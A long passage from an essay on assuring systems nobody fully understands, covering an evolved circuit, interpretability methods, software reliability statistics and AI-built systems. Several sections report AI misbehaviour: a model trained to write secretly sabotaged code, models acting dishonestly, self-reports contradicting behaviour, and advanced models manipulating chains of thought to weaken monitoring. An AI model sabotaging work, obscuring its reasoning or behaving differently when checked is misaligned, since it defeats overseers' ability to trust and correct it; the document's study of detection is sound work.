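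An engineer with a complete wiring diagram would have missed both the hidden influence between cells and the reliance on temperature. The diagram describes the chip as its makers intended it to be used, but the search wasn't limited to designs that used it that way. Investigators of legacy code don't usually face this problem, because the code's programmers also worked from the official description of the machine.

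### What the later analysis explained

Thompson later returned to the circuit with his colleague Paul Layzell. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, they warn that it may be impossible to identify the parts of such a circuit and say what each one does, which is what most people mean by understanding a machine. They disturbed the circuit and watched what changed, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips, and studied its evolutionary ancestors. They compare some of these methods to neuroscience.

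They found that the circuit is inactive during the interval it has to measure. When the input goes high, all the feedback loops settle into a fixed state within a few tens of nanoseconds and stay there. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that just ended. Power consumption was at its idle level during the pulse, and a detector they built to catch extremely short signals found none.

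Neither the simulation nor the copy made of separate chips worked. The circuit's ancestors were more helpful, and Thompson and Layzell worked out most of the explanation from the first one that responded to frequency. It oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates that depended on how long the pulse had been. In the final circuit, one part starts to oscillate after a pulse, and two other parts turn the first moments of that oscillation into a steady output. The cells with no path to the output lie along or next to the route of these signals and finely adjust their delays. But Thompson and Layzell could not establish how the length of the pulse affects the way the oscillation starts. They guessed that an electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip.

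Circuits with feedback can behave well for a long time and then suddenly change, and the short tests in an automatic search would not reveal this. Thompson and Layzell judged such a delayed failure highly unlikely in this circuit because every pulse returns it to the same fixed state. They did not need to explain the timing effect at the centre of the design to reach that judgement.

So people can partly understand a design afterwards even if nobody understood it at the start. This took a lot of work in this case, since two specialists needed a range of methods for 32 cells, and some of their measurements altered or stopped the behaviour they wanted to observe. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and another colleague, Jon Bird, had similar trouble in 2002 with other circuits produced by automatic search, including ones that stayed within the rules of normal design.

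### How much interpretability explains

A trained neural network is vastly larger than Thompson's circuit but in one respect easier to study, because researchers can read every number in it without disturbing anything, repeat a calculation exactly, and change a single value to see what happens. They still start with very little understanding of how it works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a remark that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. Thompson's circuit is a partial precedent, though nobody depended on it.

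Interpretability research explains a trained network's behaviour from its internal computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculations using 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable idea. For any one prompt, they could then graph which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the second network, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by suppressing or exchanging features in the original model.

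In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate step that it did not write out, although the graph also showed a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

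Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Each graph has gaps where the imitation fails to match the model, and it doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each point. The published examples are successes, which the researchers call existence proofs. The researchers have a partial account of what happened on some individual prompts, not an understanding of a quarter of the model, and they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate on other prompts. By contrast, when the bank's engineer works out the holiday table, she has explained every payment that the table affects.

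A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, looks for relationships that hold across prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it to search for the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. A language model's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, h, which passes through a series of layers before the model produces a word. The researchers measured how a small change in h at one layer changes the activity in the last layer, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix, J, of the kind mathematicians call a Jacobian. Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's own final step for choosing words gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activity makes the model more likely to say, either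 now or later.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers 8 without writing "spider", but "spider" is visible through the lens. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

The lens typically shows about 25 of these word patterns active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. It mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, usually a word or part of a word, and its output is close to noise in the first third of the layers. But these patterns can matter far more than their share of the activity suggests. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the active ones, the model still wrote fluently and did about as well on multiple-choice questions, but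 its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Nobody can convert either result into a percentage of behaviour explained.

Naur's test of whether someone has a theory of a program was whether they could change it successfully. Researchers using the lens have passed a modest version of this test. If a model reasons with concepts that it might later mention, training it to describe its conduct differently should change that conduct. The researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks. The lens now showed words such as "honest" during those tasks, and removing the patterns corresponding to these words undid most of the improvement.

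As with Thompson's circuit, a narrow question can be easier to answer than a general one. Anthropic took a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, and gave it ordinary programming requests. At the start of its responses, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which it didn't show for an unmodified model. This is encouraging for an assessor looking for a hidden aim, but the researchers already knew that this model had one, and roughly what it was. An assessor who finds nothing suspicious in a new model can't tell whether it has no hidden aim or the lens missed it. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Anthropic says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a publicly available model.

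### Asking the AI that did the work

Thompson's search left only bit strings and their scores, whereas an AI agent leaves logs and can still answer questions, which is a good objection to treating AI-designed systems like his circuit. The agent also produces more documentation than most programmers would be willing to write. In Naur's compiler example, group B's successors went wrong after they lost contact with group A. A company can stay in contact with the agent for as long as the model remains available.

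Much of this is right for ordinary code. If an agent explains that a routine skips cancelled orders, an engineer doesn't have to trust the explanation, because she can run the routine on a cancelled order and check. The same agents can read old code, so the bank benefits too.

The objection is weaker when the question is why the agent made a choice. A model generally has no memory of last year's work beyond the records someone gives it, so asking it about an old decision is more like hiring a fast reader to go through the retired programmer's files than like phoning the programmer. Its answer may be sensible without being the actual reason for the decision. People also misremember their reasons, particularly after thirty years, so the difference is one of degree. With AI, though, researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of itself with its internal workings.

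Some of the results from Gurnee and colleagues suggest that what a model writes can reflect how it produces its answers. In one experiment, they asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before the model answered, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said rugby. Its report therefore came from its internal state. Models also appear to use their written reasoning. Removing the word patterns harmed the model's school mathematics much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer immediately, which suggests that it was using the text to hold intermediate results.

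Other results show how much such reports leave out. The researchers split the model's internal representation of each concept into the part that the lens detects, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They then tried to change the model's answers by swapping one part or the other with that of a different concept. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the large part did so in only 5%. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore has hardly any direct effect on its answers.

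What a model says about its behaviour can even contradict what it does. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This shows that an answer about a behaviour can come from a different place in the model than the behaviour itself. It doesn't show how often models misdescribe themselves in normal use, because the researchers intervened deliberately.

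The question can also change which concepts the model is using. In another test, a model had to supply the next word of a sentence that called for an adjective. It supplied one, but the lens showed no sign of the word "adjective". When the researchers instead asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the sentence. An explanation requested afterwards may likewise be something the model works out because of the request. It could well be true, but it would be new reasoning about the decision rather than a record of how the model made it.

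Logs from the time avoid that difficulty. The most informative of them is the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. But in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He gave two reasons, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their chains of thought, which makes these weaker evidence of what the models intend. The models can also sometimes complete complex, multi-step tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring itself and has little to gain from exaggerating its problems, so the admission deserves some weight. The logs of future agents may therefore be less informative than those of today's agents, even if they are longer.

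A second AI could check the first one's explanations. This will catch some errors, but the people in charge then have to decide whether to believe the checker. Jeannot (2026) writes in *The Industrialization of Research* that if machines produce scientific theories that no person derived, people may need machines to explain them as well, and he sees no obvious way out of that dependency.

The way to avoid it is to accept an explanation only after it has made a prediction that could have failed. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they labelled groups of features before measuring the effect of suppressing them. An assessor can test an agent's account of its work in the same way. If the agent says that a step prevents a certain error, someone should remove the step and see whether the error appears. The agent's honesty and memory then matter much less than how many explanations the company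 can afford to test.

### What the three systems' owners could recover

The bank could probably recover most of what it needs to know about the payments program. People wrote every part of it to handle payments, so an engineer can propose a purpose for each part and check that explanation against old rules and old payments. An AI agent could do much of the reading. To test the agent's explanation that an obscure routine corrects for currency rounding, for example, the team can run a copy of the program without that routine on data from a few hundred past nights and compare the totals. Some patches will remain unexplained, especially those that dealt with a supplier or a law that everyone has forgotten. The work might take months, but its results would last because the program hardly changes.

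The kernel's engineers know what it should compute but not why it is fast. They can ask the agent why, then reorder the instructions and check whether the speed changes as the agent predicted. Thompson's experience suggests they should also test conditions that the search never included, because a search on real hardware can exploit any feature of that hardware that raises the score. The kernel is far easier to analyse than his circuit because its instructions have defined meanings. But the company replaces it every two weeks, so a full explanation could be out of date before anyone finishes it. It makes more sense to ask a narrow question that matters for every version, such as whether the kernel can ever write outside its own area of memory.

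For the successor model, the laboratory would have to recover both the reasons behind the recipe and the workings of the weights. It has the agents' logs for the recipe, and it can test a claimed reason by training a small model with one change left out. Suppose the agents made 20 changes. Leaving out each one in turn takes 20 extra training runs, but this can miss cases where two changes matter only in combination. Testing every combination would take 2^20 runs, more than a million. A human team's reasons, where they are sound, reduce the number of combinations to test because they indicate which changes should affect each other. The agents' logs might do the same, if somebody tests enough of them to find out how far to trust the rest. Results from small models also may not hold for the full-sized one.

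The laboratory could study the weights roughly as well as if people had designed the model, because circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens work on the finished network, regardless of who wrote the training code. That could change if agents redesign the architecture, since both methods were made for the type of network that current language models use. The laboratory would have less idea of where to look, however, because its supervisors would first have to find out from the logs what the agents had rewarded.

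## Judging what years of service prove

The bank's payments program has a long history of use, which the kernel and the successor model lack. Even if the bank's engineers never learn what some routines are for, they can count the nights on which the program ran without a known error. People who find the legacy precedent reassuring rely heavily on this kind of evidence. It doesn't depend on anyone's explanation of the program, which could be wrong. How much it proves depends on the length of the record and on some conditions that engineers can't confirm from the record.

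### How much a clean record proves

Each night's run is a demand, meaning one occasion on which the program has to do its job. Suppose the program fails on any given night with probability p, and one night's result doesn't affect the next. As with the randomly chosen comprehension audits, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier the bank would have to be to see no failures. Statisticians commonly set the limit at the value of p that would make such luck a one-in-twenty event:

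(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A program with a higher failure rate would produce a failure-free record this long less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 10,000 clean runs, the bound for the payments program is 0.0003, or 0.03% per run. At one run a night, a program failing at that rate would produce a wrong total every nine years on average. Ruling out lower failure rates takes much longer.

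| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence | Time at one run a night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8,200 years |

The bound is pessimistic. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out what to expect instead. If an observer knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, she should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. After 27 years without a failure, then, she should give the payments program an even chance of another 27, and about a 73% chance of getting through the next ten. An engineer could give it better odds only if she had good reasons, beyond this record, to trust it.

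### What must hold for the record to count

These calculations assume that the program stays the same, that future use resembles past use, and that people notice every failure. An update can introduce faults that no earlier run could have exposed. Even if nobody changes the code, the way it is used can change and failures can go unnoticed.

Unnoticed failures raise the bound on p. If people notice only a fraction d of the failures, a quiet record limits only the rate of noticed failures, d × p, so the bound on p rises to 3/(d × n). If the bank would notice only one wrong total in ten, its bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or about one wrong total a year. If it would never notice a wrong total, 10,000 quiet nights are no evidence that the totals are right.

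Similarity between past and future use is harder to express as a number. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has an annex on judging existing software by its operating history. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) considered the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They calculate that software that acts on demand needs 30,000 failure-free demands to meet the standard's strictest safety level at 95% confidence. Judged only by its number of failure-free demands, the payments program would reach the next level down. But assessors had told Ladkin that many developers want to put their operating hours into the formula and read off a safety level, which he and Littlewood warn generally won't work.

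In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The developer would naturally leave maintenance sessions out of the operating history. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though the customer's inputs match the old ones in every other respect. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require the mix of inputs to be identical to the old one, not just similar. In another example, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

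When Ladkin and Littlewood wrote, a standards project was defining what developers must show before they can call software "proven in use" under IEC 61508. The draft requirements referred to the same annex. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, anyone who uses the annex's mathematics has to show that the program always gives the same output for the same input, that it carries nothing over from one run to the next, and that its chance of failure stays constant. The logs must include every failure, even one that another fault hid at the time, and there must be very high assurance that no unrecorded condition, such as a GPS signal, influenced the results. They add that such an evaluation is rarely enough on its own and that assessors usually also need to know about the software's internal design.

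A record of service can only partly replace understanding, because it takes some understanding to know whether the record counts as evidence. Suppose the holiday table in the payments program ends in 2030. Every night in the record falls within the dates the table covers, so the record contains no evidence about what the program will do after that. An engineer who knew what the table was for would see the problem at once.

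The bank is still in a fairly good position. Tonight's payments look much like last night's, the program's job is easy to define, and customers complain when money doesn't arrive. For a program like this, a careful assessor could accept the 0.03% bound as roughly right for the next few years, if somebody checks for dates and amounts that the program has never processed.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

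A bank might tolerate a wrong total every nine years, but aircraft systems must be far more reliable. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly for 30 years, a system that only just meets the requirement still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure.

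Nobody can show by testing alone that a flight system has no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli considered a system with exactly that chance of failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. On average, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years, to see a single failure. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

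Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that, between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, so decades of use would leave most of those faults in place.

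Butler and Finelli found one way around the problem for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If the flight system needed only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.32 years instead of 1.14 million. This doesn't help flight systems, which take in about ten inputs a second, but it could help the bank. If a copy of the payments program can process a night's payments in one minute, 30,000 trial nights take three weeks instead of 82 years. The bank would also need 30,000 realistic sets of payments and an independent way to find the correct total for each. Preparing these could take far longer than running the program.

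*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at its strictest safety level, although another part of the standard says that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only a thousand. She has to be almost that confident before the test begins. In other branches of engineering, such confidence comes from well-understood theory, simple designs and small changes to trusted designs. Where a failure could kill people, therefore, a service record of realistic length cannot make up for a design that nobody understands.

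### Whether old code still behaves as designed

Defenders of the precedent can reply that long use also improves a program by exposing faults that people can then fix, and that old code therefore usually does what its designers intended. A security flaw lets the right input make a program do something its designers didn't intend. Such flaws are a good way to test the claim because people publish them with dates.

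Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. It traced 140 flaws, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, to the versions that introduced them. Eighty-seven of the flaws (62%) were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a statistical model suggested that people had found about two-thirds of them by the end. But progress was slow, since finding half of these older flaws took at least 2.6 years.

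The old code produced somewhat fewer flaws than its share of the code would suggest. Its share of the flaws matched its 61% share of the final version, but it made up more of the code earlier in the study and averaged about 74% across the 15 versions. The decline in reports is also hard to interpret because Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Fewer reports could mean that fewer flaws remained, or that people were searching newer code instead.

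Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found less improvement. It concluded that the data could not exclude the possibility that flaws were discovered at a constant rate over long periods. Ozment and Schechter reply that the database he used did not reliably record when flaws first entered the code. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, supports them. It examined 263 flaws from 22 years of OpenBSD and 1,630 from nine years of the Firefox web browser. Both products became more secure with time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code had been when it was new.

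Google (2024) makes the strongest case for old code. It argues that flaws decay exponentially, so if they last λ years on average, a fraction e^(−t/λ) of them remains after t years. With an average of 2.5 years, e^(−2) or about 14% would remain after five years, so new code would have 7.4 times the flaw density of five-year-old code. Longer average lifetimes from an outside study of open-source software give a ratio of 3.4. Google calculated these ratios from the lifetimes rather than by counting the flaws in code of each age.

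Google has had a practical test of the idea that old code produces fewer flaws over time. Around 2019, the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began writing new code in languages that prevent memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, but left most of the old code in place. The share of Android's security flaws that came from memory-safety errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that it had dropped below 20%. If the old code had kept producing flaws at the same rate, the change would have made little difference for years. Google was also making its old code safer in other ways, which may account for some of the fall.

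These studies support the claim that old code is often better than new code, but only for code that people keep examining. Flaws disappear because people find and fix them, not because the code ages. Researchers and attackers all over the world study Android and OpenBSD, whereas perhaps nobody has examined the bank's program since its authors retired. The lifetimes also come only from flaws that people have found, so the average leaves out any flaw that everybody has missed for 25 years.

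*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) gives direct evidence that a record with few reported flaws can reflect a lack of attention. It covers 700 releases of 38 popular software packages and records when people disclosed the first few exploitable flaws in each release. If a new release has many flaws that are easy to find, the first should be found quickly and later ones more slowly. In 62% of releases, however, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the first wait was typically about one and a half times as long as the second. Clark and colleagues call this early period without disclosed flaws the honeymoon.

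The researchers attribute the honeymoon, in which a release's first reported flaw takes longer to appear than its second, to attackers needing time to learn a new system. Consistent with this, 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unreported for at least one whole release. Reused code shortened the honeymoon, presumably because attackers already knew it. The effect is moderate, since the first wait would have been longer than the second in about half of releases even if flaws had turned up at a constant rate. It is still evidence against the common assumption that a product with no known flaws after three months has passed its hardest test.

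### Records that misled people

The most expensive example of reuse is probably the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. About 37 seconds after ignition, the software tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a format that couldn't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the guidance unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had already failed for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engines as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

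Ariane 4's engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected because the number could never get that large on their rocket. The inquiry board found that outside reviewers could not easily notice this reasoning among all the documents. The part of the software that failed served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the team had kept it partly because they thought it unwise to change something that worked. The software's use on Ariane 5 did not resemble its past use, and its clean record gave people a reason not to check for differences.

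The Horizon accounting system, which the Post Office introduced in British branches from 1999, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, reported that the figures were wrong. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was reliable and treated the shortfalls as theft, fraud or carelessness. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and between 1999 and 2015 they convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court ruled that the system contained many bugs and that its earlier version had been far from robust.

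Horizon broke the statistical assumption that people notice failures. Its users did notice them, but the Post Office, which judged the system's reliability, recorded many of them as human wrongdoing, so they never counted against the software. An assessor who had asked the Post Office for Horizon's service record would have received a much cleaner one than the system deserved. The same could happen at the bank if staff routinely correct odd totals by hand and blame the branch that sent the figures.

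In 2026, AI models began to find old flaws in software that specialists had trusted for years. Anthropic reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw was therefore present during the years Ozment and Schechter studied, when the rate of reports fell by half. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times. By the rule of three, five million clean runs imply a failure rate below one in a million, but only for inputs like those the tools had tried. A capable attacker deliberately looks for different inputs, so security can't rest on the assumption that future use will resemble past use once such an attacker takes an interest.

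Compilers have an even longer record of everyday use, and defenders of unread code rely on them as a precedent. In May 2026 the compiler engineer Justin Lebar set AI agents to look for bugs in LLVM, which many programming languages use to produce machine code. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) reports that they found hundreds of plausible bugs in an afternoon, for a little over $10,000. In the part of LLVM for ordinary desktop and server processors, they reported almost two a minute. Lebar also had an AI model write a tool that feeds random programs to a compiler and checks the results. Within about ten days, the tool found about 80 programs that Nvidia's closed-source compiler translates wrongly, though several may share a cause.

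Lebar had gone through only about 20% of the reports for desktop and server processors, and he says the agents are sometimes wrong. Some of the bugs may also be recent, since developers change LLVM constantly. But one of the 30 or so he had examined alarmed him. LLVM sometimes splits in two an operation that must happen in a single step. He estimates that this would be harmless 99% of the time and would corrupt data the other 1%. A company that suffered such an error would probably see a strange value and blame its own program. Like the false shortfalls in Horizon, the failure could happen many times without being recorded as a fault in the compiler.

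These discoveries show that a long absence of reported faults doesn't mean there are none, even in compilers and OpenBSD, which millions of people depend on in ordinary use without trouble. The same kind of search could also help the owners of legacy software. The bank could have agents search the payments program, and if a thorough search found little, the program's lack of reported faults would be much stronger evidence than it is now.

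### The records of the three systems

The payments program has the best record of the three, and its 0.03% bound is useful because the job is simple and each night resembles the last. Before relying on that bound, an assessor should find out who would notice a wrong total and how often staff correct totals by hand. The bank could also compare a few hundred old totals with other banks' records of the same payments. If it checked 300 and found no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% a night on the rate of unnoticed errors. This bound is much weaker than 0.03%, but it doesn't depend on anyone having complained.

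The kernel has at most two weeks of service before the company replaces it. Being quick to test partly makes up for this short record. If comparing one calculation with the reference program takes a thousandth of a second, three million comparisons take 50 minutes and bound the error rate at one in a million. But a busy kernel might run a billion times a day, and at that error rate it would produce a thousand wrong results. Most would pass unnoticed, since a neural network usually gives a plausible answer even when one of its calculations is slightly off. The comparisons would also have to use numbers like those real models produce.

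The successor model has no service record before its release. Afterwards it could answer a million requests a day, but users often mistake a flattering or subtly wrong answer for a good one, so the number of complaints would be a poor measure of the number of failures. If people carefully checked 3,000 randomly chosen answers and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%, which still allows a thousand bad answers a day. That bound holds only if the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking, and if future users make similar kinds of requests.

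Even if the laboratory's earlier models caused no disasters, a short record of this kind gives little assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider this kind of evidence too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successful models, the tenth would still have a 9% chance of failure, which is far too high if failure means a disaster. The formula also assumes that the laboratory made all ten models in the same way, which may not hold if people chose the recipes for the first nine and agents chose most of the recipe for the tenth.

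## Judging what is left of the record after a change

A service record is evidence about the version of the program that was in use at the time. The bank has had 10,000 clean nights, but probably not with exactly the same program on all of them. Over 27 years, governments declare new holidays and banks adopt new payment formats. Each time somebody edited the program to keep up, the earlier nights became weaker evidence about the later ones.

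### Why old software changes too

Meir Lehman studied successive releases of an IBM operating system in the 1970s. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), he proposed a law of continuing change, under which a program that people use for real-world work must keep changing or become less and less satisfactory. Another of his laws is that these changes make the program more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. Lehman exempted programs that a fixed specification completely defines, because changes in the world can't make the specification wrong.

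David Parnas described the same decay in *Software Aging* (1994). Software ages when its owners fail to update it, and also when the people who change it don't understand the original design, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". After enough of these changes, a programmer has to know both the design and all the exceptions to it, and eventually nobody knows both. This happened to Naur's compiler in the ten years after its authors lost touch with it.

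Lehman and Parnas generalised from the systems they knew, but their account fits most of what people report about legacy software. It helps defenders of the legacy precedent in one way, because banks have spent decades changing programs they only partly understood, and service has continued. If AI-designed systems differ, it must be in how often they change, how much changes each time, and whether anyone knows what a change affects.

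### How fast AI-built systems change

In the public AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024 (an increase of 183%). This is less than the eightfold rise per engineer at Anthropic. Lines of code exaggerate the change in what programs do, but the fall in review comments per line suggests that the people who approve the changes may also know less about them.

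New versions also reach users quickly. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Anthropic released version 2.1.181 of Claude Code, its coding agent, on 17 June. Release notes from 4 September, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), mention version 2.1.252. If Anthropic skipped no numbers, it released nearly one version a day.

Models change less often than software. The three unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified finished training between July and October, so on average they were at most nine weeks apart. But each new model is a much bigger change than a software update. A patch to the payments program leaves most of its routines unchanged, and the team can list the lines that differ. A round of training can alter every weight in a network, and nobody could work out from a list of the altered weights which behaviours to recheck.

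### How much of the record carries over

Suppose the bank patches the payments program after 10,000 clean nights, and the patched version runs for 300 nights without a known error. All 10,300 nights count if the patch made no difference to reliability, but only the last 300 count if it could have affected anything. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of failure on the next attempt after n successes in n attempts. The chance of a wrong total tomorrow is therefore about 0.01% if the whole record counts and 0.33% if only the new nights do.

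Regulators often want a new or changed system to be compared with the one it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give the example of a simplified American approval process for medical devices, in which the maker must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. French law similarly requires a changed railway system to be at least as safe overall as it was before. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, group these comparative claims with claims that software is "proven in use".

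Littlewood and colleagues turn this kind of claim into a calculation. The assessor chooses a bound p for the old version's failure rate and states her doubt, α, that the old version met it. She also states her confidence, c, that the new version is no worse than the old one. She doesn't have to say anything else about the new version. The method then finds the highest expected failure rate that is consistent with her answers. Before the new version has run at all, and as long as c is greater than α, that rate is

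1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

If c is the confidence that the old version met the bound, and α is the probability that the new version is worse, then the probability that the old version met the bound and the new one is no worse is at least c − α. In that case, the new version meets the bound too. For the remaining probability, the method assumes that the new version fails every time. If the bank is 95% sure that the old program failed on fewer than 0.03% of nights, and 90% sure that the patch made nothing worse, the method gives the patched program about a 15% chance of failing on any given night.

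That is absurdly high, but a program that failed so often would give itself away almost immediately, so a modest number of clean runs brings the figure down. Applying the formulas to the bank gives these results:

| Confidence that the patched program is no worse | Worst expected failure rate before it runs | After 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.14% |
| 90% | 15% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.04% |

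With 90% confidence, the bank can claim an expected rate of 0.05%, far below the 0.33% it could claim from the new nights alone. More clean nights hardly help after that. The figure would still be about 0.032% after 3,000 of them, and it can never fall below 0.03%, because the assessor has not claimed anything better for the old program. To claim a lower rate, she would need grounds to think that the old program was much more reliable than its bound, or had no faults. The paper leaves open how best to establish that a program has no faults, although a good operating history and results from related products can help.

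Littlewood and colleagues show that even an assessor who is certain that the new version is better will be too optimistic if she starts from her estimate for the old version and updates it as clean runs come in. In one of their examples, this method gives an expected failure rate after 100,000 clean runs that is only about a third of the cautious figure. The method is too optimistic because the replacement for a bad system may be only mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass many tests that a bad one would fail.

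The weak point of the method is the number c. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has estimated it. They suggest grounds for confidence, such as a programmer's success in fixing earlier bugs, or a change that only adds safety checks. They also warn that a more reliable component can make a system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs from it. An engineer who knows which routine she edited and what else uses it can make a reasonable case for a c of 90%. Someone who approved a change without reading it can't, so how much of the record survives depends on what people understand about the change.

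### Running many copies instead of waiting

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an AI agent makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 hours of operation. By the rule of three, this takes about 30,000 hours without a serious error, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running. If the developer replaces the agent every seven weeks and none of the earlier record counts, each version runs for only 1,176 hours, and a clean record of that length can't rule out a serious error about every 16 days.

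The developer can answer this by counting the hours of every copy. Twenty-six copies running at once accumulate 30,576 hours in the same seven weeks. A popular model runs in far more copies than that, so it could pass 30,000 hours within a day. Fast replacement is therefore not an obstacle in itself, and an AI system in heavy use can gather more hours of evidence in a week than most legacy programs do in decades.

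But running extra copies doesn't shorten the wait for a tax year to end, a security certificate to expire, or a fault that takes months to develop. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to regularly switch off the electrical power on Boeing 787s. A counter in the generator control software would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the aircraft could then lose all AC power. If 26 copies of that software had each run for 49 days, they would have accumulated more than 1,270 days of operation, but none would have run long enough for the counter to overflow.

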